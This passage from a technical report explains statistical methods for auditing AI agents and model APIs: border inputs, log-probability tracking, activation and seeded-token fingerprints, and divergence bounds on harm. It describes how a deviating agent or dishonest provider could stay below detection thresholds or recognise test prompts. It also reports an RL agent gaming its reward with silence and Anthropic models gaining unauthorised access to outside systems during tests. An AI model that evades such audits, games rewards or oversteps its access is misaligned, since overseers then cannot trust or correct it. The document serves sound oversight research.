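Chauvin and colleagues capture this effect in a signal-to-noise ratio. They write it with matrices, but it is equivalent to

SNR² = Var(v) / T²,

where v is how much each token's score moves per unit of change in the model's parameters, and the variance weights each token by its probability. Their proof shows that, after n responses from a model that has changed by a small amount ε, the log-likelihood ratio is roughly normally distributed with a mean of nε²SNR²/2. The KL divergence per response is therefore about ε²SNR²/2. In the example, one of two equally likely tokens moves by 0.01, which gives a variance of 0.000025. At a temperature of 1, half of that is the 0.0000125 nats in the first row.

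Their main theorem covers the limit as the temperature approaches zero. When a single token has the highest score, its probability approaches 1 so quickly that the variance shrinks exponentially, and the ratio falls to zero despite the division by T². When two or more tokens tie, the variance approaches a positive number, so the ratio grows without limit unless the change moves all the tied scores by the same amount. A change in a random direction has zero probability of doing that. The formula for the divergence holds only for small changes in the probabilities. The true divergence between a changed model and an even choice between two tokens levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as in the last row of the table.

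The researchers call prompts with such ties border inputs. Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but they found many in real services. They attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between runs of the model.

In the B3IT method, the auditor first sends random one-token prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. Sending each prompt three times takes the fewest requests per border input found, unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs. The auditor then collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs. To check the model later, the auditor sends each of the five prompts three more times.

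An answer that appears in only one of the two samples suggests a change, but when two answers are equally likely, an unchanged model gives the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore calculate the total variation distance between the old and new answers to each prompt and compare the average over the five prompts with a threshold. If the two answers to a single border input were equally likely, an auditor who allowed a false accusation rate of one in a million would need 21 identical answers in a row to report a change.

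The researchers tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which they altered by further training, by removing parameters or by adding noise. B3IT's AUROC averaged 90% across all alterations, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. For the same money, the test by Gao and colleagues reached only 61%, even at a temperature of zero. It reached 88% at $67 a year, about 30 times the cost. B3IT's AUROC was still 87% for models altered by a single step of further training on one example.

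As with IRIS, an AUROC this high still falls far short of this report's standard of proof. If the scores were normally distributed, a single check with a false accusation rate of one in a million would detect such a change only 0.2% of the time, so the auditor would have to combine many checks.

Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 inexpensive commercial services, which offered 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the services with 1,000 prompts and on 76% with 2,000. The figure was 78% when they included services that answer only after some reasoning. Two services hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of these, in which the company had redirected requests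 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

B3IT compares a service's answers with its earlier answers, so it cannot show that the service was running the claimed model when the comparison began. It can also miss departures that leave the model unchanged. If the software around a model changes an agent's behaviour only on certain orders, the answers to one-token prompts stay the same.

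### Recording more than the action

To write text, an agent's model first turns the situation into activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates the logits. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token, and the software draws a token using those probabilities. If these later steps are the same under both policies, then by the data-processing inequality the text carries no more evidence of a departure than the probabilities do, and the probabilities carry no more than the activations do.

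Auditors can need far fewer records if the log includes the probability behind each order as well as the order itself. If the logged probabilities were exact, a single entry of 0.51 instead of 0.50 would prove that the agent leans towards A. Real records are noisy because the same model gives slightly different probabilities on different runs. Suppose this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the deviation shifts the logarithm of the probability by δ. The divergence per record is then δ²/(2σ²). For the 51% agent, δ is 0.0198, so a σ of 0.02 gives a divergence of 0.49 nats per record. The auditor then needs about 42 records, compared with 102,000 if the log contains only the orders. If σ is five times as large, the auditor needs 25 times as many records.

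Some services return the logarithm of the probability (log-probability) of each of the most likely tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on these values. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The auditor makes ten such requests on each of two dates, averages each token's log-probability for each date and measures how far the averages have moved. To judge whether the movement is more than noise, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses between the two dates and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large.

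Shuffling makes few assumptions about the noise, but it limits how strong the evidence can be. There are only 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, and swapping the groups doesn't change the result. So even if the model has changed completely, the test can't achieve a false accusation rate below about one in 92,000. An auditor who wants a rate of one in a million needs at least 12 responses from each date.

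Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. The table compares it with the test by Gao and colleagues and with a test of the model's accuracy on 100 algebra questions. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Evidence recorded | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
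| Text of longer responses | 67.0% | $146 |

The log-probability test could detect a single step of further training. It could also detect the removal of one parameter in 1,024, while the text-based test was similarly reliable only when half the parameters were removed. All three tests performed poorly on low-rank adaptation, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and changes a model's parameters much less. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, as AUROC differed by about one percentage point between the shortest and longest prompts.

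The researchers then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only when the measured difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the service's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might expect more stability. They had no independent record of what had changed. When they asked four providers about the earlier cases, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

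This method depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the reseller OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which blocked the cheapest form of the test there. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model. The test also examines only the first token, so it misses changes that appear later in a response, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

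Activations can reveal a change even faster. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check called Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a short fingerprint of the activations along with the text. To make the fingerprint, the provider multiplies the activations by a random matrix that it shares with the auditor. This reduces thousands of numbers per token to as few as two, while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, calculates a fingerprint with the same matrix and measures how far apart the two fingerprints are.

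The researchers tested whether this could expose a provider that stores a model's parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16 to save money. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, fingerprints from two output tokens gave an AUROC above 99.9%. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took about 16 tokens. When the provider and the auditor used the same type of hardware, the fingerprints took up less than half a byte per token.

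Activation fingerprints do not verify how the software chose the tokens. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send perfect fingerprints. This would not save the provider the cost of running the correct model. But an agent that deliberately chose A too often would pass, and so would software that draws several responses from the correct model and returns the one it prefers.

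### Fixing the random numbers

Computers usually make random choices with pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce every number. If the auditor fixes the seed in advance and logs it, the claimed policy prescribes exactly one action in each situation instead of allowing several.

Suppose the supplier agent must draw a number between 0 and 1 for each order and choose A if the number is below 0.50. An agent that secretly uses 0.51 makes the wrong choice whenever the number falls between 0.50 and 0.51, which happens on 1% of orders. If the auditor can reproduce the numbers exactly, a single wrong choice proves the deviation, and the auditor has a 95% chance of finding one after only about 300 orders.

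The agent cannot avoid this by leaning in a cleverer way. The prescribed actions follow P and the actual actions follow Q, so they must differ at least as often as the total variation distance between the two policies. A log of

n = ln(1/β) / (total variation distance)

actions is therefore always enough, if the distance is measured for a single action and the agent deviates equally on every action. For the supplier agent, the distance is simply the size of its lean. The required length now grows in proportion to 1/ε when the agent dilutes its deviation, instead of 1/ε².

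| Share of orders to A | Orders needed without the seed | Orders needed with the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4,100 | 60 |
| 51% | 102,000 | 300 |
| 50.5% | 409,000 | 600 |
| 50.05% | 41 million | 6,000 |

The auditor does not need to know Q either. In the previous section, an agent with a million suppliers favoured an unknown half of them by one percentage point, and the auditor needed 23 million orders to detect it. With logged seeds, 300 orders are enough for this agent too.

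Seeds help less with departures in rare situations, because the situation still has to occur. If the agent always picks A on one order in a million, it departs from the prescribed choice on half of those orders. The auditor needs about 6 million orders for a 95% chance of seeing a departure, instead of 28 million. An auditor who can also replay the situation needs only five test orders.

All of this assumes that the agent cannot choose its own seeds. Otherwise it could try different seeds until one prescribed A. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) solved this problem for networks of computers. An earlier system, PeerReview, had each computer keep a tamper-evident log that others could replay with a reference program, but this worked only for programs that made no random choices. Publishing the seeds would have made random programs replayable but would also have let everyone predict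 their future choices. In the supplier example, a supplier that knew it would get the next order could raise its price.

In CSAR, the computers first create a starting value together. Each computer picks a random number and sends the others a cryptographic commitment to it, so that computer cannot change its number later. They then reveal the numbers and combine them. The result is random if at least one participant is honest.

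The computer under audit uses this value to calculate a chain of further values. Each step requires the computer's private key, but anyone can check the step with the matching public key. The computer then derives its random numbers from these values, so an auditor can verify all past numbers without being able to predict the next. On the hardware of the time, generating a number took less than 20 millionths of a second and verifying it took less than 10.

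Backes and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest computer can still calculate its own future numbers. An agent that did this could rearrange its tasks so that the orders it cared about got the numbers that prescribed A. The auditor therefore also has to fix which number goes with which order.

### Replaying a language model with its seed

Karvonen and colleagues apply the same idea to language models in a test called Token-DiFR, which relies on a common way of drawing tokens called the Gumbel-max trick. The software uses the seed to generate random noise for each token, multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this is equivalent to drawing tokens with the model's usual probabilities.

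The provider generates a response with a seed that the auditor knows. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished response into a trusted copy of the model. Because the whole response already exists, the copy can process all the tokens at once, typically three to five times as fast as generating them. For each position, the auditor recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the trusted copy's logits and finds the token with the highest total. The score is zero if the provider chose the same token, and otherwise it is the difference between the two tokens' totals, up to a fixed maximum. The auditor averages the scores and flags the provider if the average is higher than honest copies of the model produce.

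The auditor has to average because even an honest replay does not match perfectly. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, wrote 80 different responses.

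Such differences change a token only when two totals are very close. Over 98% of tokens matched in most of the researchers' honest set-ups, but only 95 to 97% matched for Qwen3-30B-A3B with some combinations of hardware and software. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens match, depending on the model, because one token often has nearly all the probability. Tokens chosen in those cases provide little evidence about how the software makes its random choices.

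For Llama 3.1 8B, about 99% of tokens matched in honest set-ups, and 92% matched when the provider stored the parameters in 4 bits. If we treat these rates as exact and the tokens as independent, each token provides 0.10 nats of evidence on average, and the working rule gives about 140 tokens to detect the change. Token-DiFR also uses the size of each mismatch, which provides more evidence.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The honest comparison data came from several hardware set-ups, which makes small deviations harder to detect.

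| Deviation | AUROC, 300 tokens | AUROC, 1,000 tokens | AUROC, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parameters in 4 bits | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Intermediate results in 8 bits | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 56% | 62% | 77% |

When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

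Token-DiFR also checks how the software picks tokens, which activation fingerprints cannot do. To test this, the researchers added a fault that made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The average score revealed the fault for Llama 3.1 8B but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B, where averaging hid the few large mismatches among many small ones, as it does with other rare but telling actions. When the researchers used only the highest 0.01% of scores, they achieved an AUROC of 100% with 10,000 tokens.

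A deviation is harder for a provider to disguise when the auditor knows the seed. In one simulation, a provider stored parameters in 4 bits, then lowered the temperature until its text was, on average, as surprising as the correct model's. A test based on average surprise then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the deviation because the provider had to match particular tokens, not just an average.

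Numerical noise weakens the guarantee that a single wrong action proves a deviation. Suppose noise makes 1% of an honest supplier agent's choices differ from the replay, while 2% of the 51% agent's choices differ. Each order then provides 0.004 nats of evidence, and by the working rule detection takes about 3,500 orders. That is a twentieth of the 69,000 needed without the seed, but far more than the 300 needed with the seed and no noise. Ignoring close calls would not help, because this agent makes its wrong choices only when the random number is close to 0.50.

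Token-DiFR requires the model's parameters, so outsiders can use it only on open models, but a developer can use it on its own services. The provider must also let the auditor set the seed and must disclose how its software draws tokens. The researchers did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one propose tokens.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so an auditor needs no seed and can test many public services without the providers' help. But a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for such requests. The researchers tried this test on five services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens for each. Groq's results were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three services differed more. Two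 of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older conversation format with different default instructions, so the auditor had replayed the right model with slightly different input. This probably explains much of the difference.

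## How much harm a small divergence allows

An agent can do harm even if its log passes the test. If each action can do only a fixed amount of harm at most, the total harm that can go undetected grows only with the square root of the number of actions. Without such a cap, an agent can cause enormous expected losses at a divergence too small for any test to detect. Those losses come mostly from acts so unusual that the first one exposes the agent, but the log records that act only after the harm has occurred.

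### When the harm of each action has a cap

Suppose one action can do between zero and B of harm. (B stands for an amount here, not for the second supplier.) Replacing P with Q shifts an amount of probability equal to the total variation distance, and each unit of probability shifted adds at most B. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance in terms of the KL divergence D(Q||P), written D for short, which gives

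extra expected harm per action ≤ B × (total variation distance) ≤ B√(D/2).

Pinsker's inequality can be proved by dividing the actions into two groups, those more probable under Q than under P and all the others. The first group has probability q under Q and p under P, and q − p is the total variation distance. By the data-processing inequality, grouping cannot increase the divergence, so D is at least q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. For a fixed p, this expression and its slope are zero at q = p, and its second derivative, 1/[q(1 − q)], is never below 4. The expression, and therefore D, is at least 2(q − p)².

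Suppose each order to A costs the company $100 more than an order to the other supplier. For the agent that sends 51% of its orders to A, the bound is $100 × √0.0001, or $1 per order. The true cost is also $1 per order, because the agent moves one order in 100 to A.

Over n independent actions, the bound adds up to nB√(D/2), which equals B√(n × nD/2). If the total divergence nD stays fixed, hidden harm can grow only as √n, as the number of altered actions does under the square-root rule. For a million actions with a total divergence of 0.02 nats, the harm is at most 100B. The agent that sends 200 random orders in a million to A reaches this limit, because about 100 of them would have gone to A anyway and only the rest are changed. This deviation costs the company $10,000, and no test can reliably detect it.

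The table repeats the calculation for other log lengths. The last two columns use a total of 20.5 nats, enough for the best test to detect a slight lean.

| Actions in the log | Most harm at 0.02 nats in total | Most harm at 20.5 nats in total | The same, per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10B | 320B | 0.032B |
| 1 million | 100B | 3,200B | 0.0032B |
| 100 million | 1,000B | 32,000B | 0.00032B |

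A smaller lean does less harm per order but more total harm before the auditor can detect it. By then, the 55% agent has cost the company about $20,500 and the 51% agent about $102,000. A 50.05% agent has cost it about $2 million, over 41 million orders.

Unusual actions can hide less harm because fewer of them fit within the same total divergence. If P takes each altered action only 1% of the time, a total divergence of 0.02 nats over a million actions can hide about 20B of harm. When actions depend on one another, the √n limit still holds if the total divergence is calculated with the chain rule, but B must include all the later harm one action can cause. If a single order could commit the company to supplier A for ten years, B is the extra cost of the whole contract.

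### When one action can do unlimited harm

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence may not limit the average outcome if outcomes have no cap. They studied the KL penalty that developers use when training language models to earn a high reward, but their theorem applies to any numerical outcome, including losses. If the outcome is heavy-tailed under P, then for any number M and any ε > 0, some policy Q has an average outcome above M and a divergence from P below ε.

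An outcome is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, exp(cx) × Pr(outcome above x) must grow without limit for every positive c. The condition applies to outcomes under the claimed policy, so it depends on how bad an honest agent's rare accidents can be.

Suppose an honest agent's order loses more than x dollars with probability 1/x², for every x ≥ 1. The average loss is then $2. A deviating agent raises the probability of a loss above some threshold t to 100/t, but leaves the relative probabilities of losses above t, and of those below t, unchanged. Losses above t average $2t, so the deviation adds about $200 to the average loss per order, whatever the threshold.

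| Threshold t | Probability of a larger loss under P | Probability under Q | D(Q\|\|P) per order (nats) | Average loss under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 0.13 | $202 |
| $1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 0.0017 | $202 |
| $1 billion | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001% | 0.0000024 | $202 |

Each rare loss adds to the average in proportion to its size, but adds to the divergence only through the logarithm of a probability ratio. As the threshold rises, the losses grow much faster than that logarithm, so the agent can keep the same average with a smaller divergence by making the losses rarer.

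If the loss instead exceeded x dollars with probability exp(−x/2), the honest average would still be $2, but the tail would be light. A divergence of 0.0017 nats per order could then raise the average to at most $2.12, and raising it to $202 would require a divergence of at least 95 nats per order. Kwa and colleagues prove that, in general, when the tail is light, a limited divergence allows only a limited increase in the average, and this increase shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

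The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models that score responses, and the scores looked light-tailed in most of their tests. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would create a divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They warn that future rewards may behave differently, and give the example of a stock-trading agent, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

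Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure, and any real loss has some upper limit, but that limit may be too high to help. If one order could lose $1 billion, Pinsker's inequality still allows up to $10 million of extra expected loss per order at a divergence of 0.0002 nats.

Limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1, which weights large probability ratios more heavily, can give better protection. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 9.2 nats in every row of the table, however rare the losses are. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a limit on such a divergence also limits the average outcome when the tail falls at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. This includes many heavy tails, but not the 1/x² tail of the example.

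They also trained a small language model on reward scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. With a KL penalty, the model's scores from a stronger, independent judge rose and then collapsed as it moved away from the original. With Rényi penalties, they typically rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when a model learned to produce strings of tokens that an unmodified reward model scored too highly. A developer can impose such a penalty during training, but an auditor can hardly check for it from a log, because the largest ratios belong to actions that the log probably does not contain.

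### When the claimed policy imitates people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, measure divergence over an agent's whole lifetime. They interpret it as the expected evidence that the agent is following its own policy rather than the reference policy, given the observations that would make that evidence largest. An agent limited to 10 nats over its lifetime therefore stays below the 12.9-nat floor, so no auditor can reliably flag it at the error rates used here.

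They ask what an agent can do within such a budget when the reference policy imitates people whom the developer trusts. Their idealised imitator considers every computer program that could have produced the people's actions, and halves a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Suppose an event occurs for the first time. For every program that has predicted the people's actions so far, there is a longer one that behaves identically until this event and then pursues reward by any available means. Both fit the past data equally well, so if the addition takes k bits, the imitator must give the new behaviour at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the old, even if the people would never act that way.

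An agent can therefore switch permanently to pursuing reward with a total added divergence of about k bits, or 0.693k nats. k depends mainly on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the reward. If that description added 20 bits, the added divergence would be 13.9 nats, although a real description would be longer. More training data helps little. It lengthens the shortest description of an event that has not yet happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

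The result depends on the reference policy being an imitation of the trusted people. If those people never take some action, any agent that might take it has an infinite divergence from their true policy, so any finite limit rules the action out. An imitation can't rule the action out with certainty. If it gives the action a probability of one in a million and the agent follows the same policy, the divergence between them is zero. An auditor can therefore know the claimed policy exactly and find that the agent follows it perfectly, but still not know whether the agent would do something the trusted people never would.

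Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by having Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, write a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent took over the teacher's part and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. The agent's policy could diverge from Mixtral's by at most 10 nats over each 256-token conversation in some runs, and by at most 20 in others.

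The agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences. After those, further silence was more likely under Mixtral itself, so continuing added little divergence. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations, although the divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated Mixtral's own teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%.

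Ten nats correspond to a probability ratio of about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent probably strayed further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. An auditor who knew both policies could not reliably flag the 10-nat agent from one conversation, but two conversations would provide more than 13.8 nats on average if the agent used its full budget in each. The theory has less support, because no computer can run the idealised imitator and the agent's silence was unhelpful but not dangerous.

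As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator, though they had no practical way to build one. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data gives it, and the leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the people's true policy is among the plausible explanations, an agent diverges at least as much from this imitator as from the people, so a limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people.

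*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is itself wary of novelty. It earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes it could get one as low as −L. The agent cannot rule out that an unprecedented event leads to this loss, so the prospect of such an event lowers its expected reward, and a trusted mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers a given event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. This agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and the rule blocks harmless novelties along with dangerous ones.

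### Harm that comes to light too late

The harm from a slight lean may never be detected, because the evidence can stay too weak for as long as the agent is in use. An act that P almost never takes is obvious once it is logged, but by then it has already happened. In the example with the $1 million threshold, each loss above that amount provides 18.4 nats of evidence, which is normally enough for the auditor to flag the agent after the first one. The first such loss comes after 10,000 orders on average, and by then the company has typically lost more than $1 million. A better statistical test would not have prevented this, because the earlier orders contained no sign of the deviation.

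Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records, but a review can only find such access after it has happened.

To prevent a harmful act, a check has to run before the act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a check can work for conspicuous acts, but it cannot stop a 51% lean, because the lean can't be detected from any single order.

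### When a limit on divergence does help

A limit on KL divergence is still useful when the stakes are capped and P is safe. It rules out acts that are impossible under P and restricts rare ones. If an honest agent has a small probability p of committing a given act at some point in the log, a deviating agent needs a total divergence of at least ln(1/p) nats to be certain of committing it.

If an honest agent has a 0.1% chance of committing some act in a million actions, a deviating agent with a total divergence of 0.02 nats has at most about a 1.25% chance. Pinsker's inequality alone would allow about 10%. With 6.9 nats, the deviating agent's chance can reach 100%. That divergence is below the 12.9-nat floor, so passing the test does not rule it out, and the developer has to build the stricter 0.02-nat limit into the agent.

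P must also be safe in its rare actions, which ordinary samples seldom reveal. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with a few rare bad outputs that an automatic judge overrates. Suppose the model has 100 such outputs, which together appear 0.1% of the time, and experts correct the judge on every output they review. By the paper's formulas, even 71,000 ordinary outputs are too few, because strong training against the judge with a KL penalty still has a 95% chance of producing a model that gives bad outputs at least 11% of the time. If the experts instead review samples weighted towards outputs that training might amplify, about 1,500 are enough.

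*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine several models without knowing which ones are safe. Suppose there are three models, at least two of them safe. The method draws a response from one model at random and calculates its probability under each of the three. The chance that it accepts the response is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

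The chance of a harmful response is then at most R times the average for the two safest models. If that average is one in a billion and R is 10, the limit is one in 100 million. Because the method caps the probability of every individual response, the expected harm is also at most R times the safe models' average, even when the harm is heavy-tailed. But separately trained models often give very different probabilities to the same response, and the method then frequently gives no answer. The guarantee applies to one response at a time, so harm can still build up over many responses.
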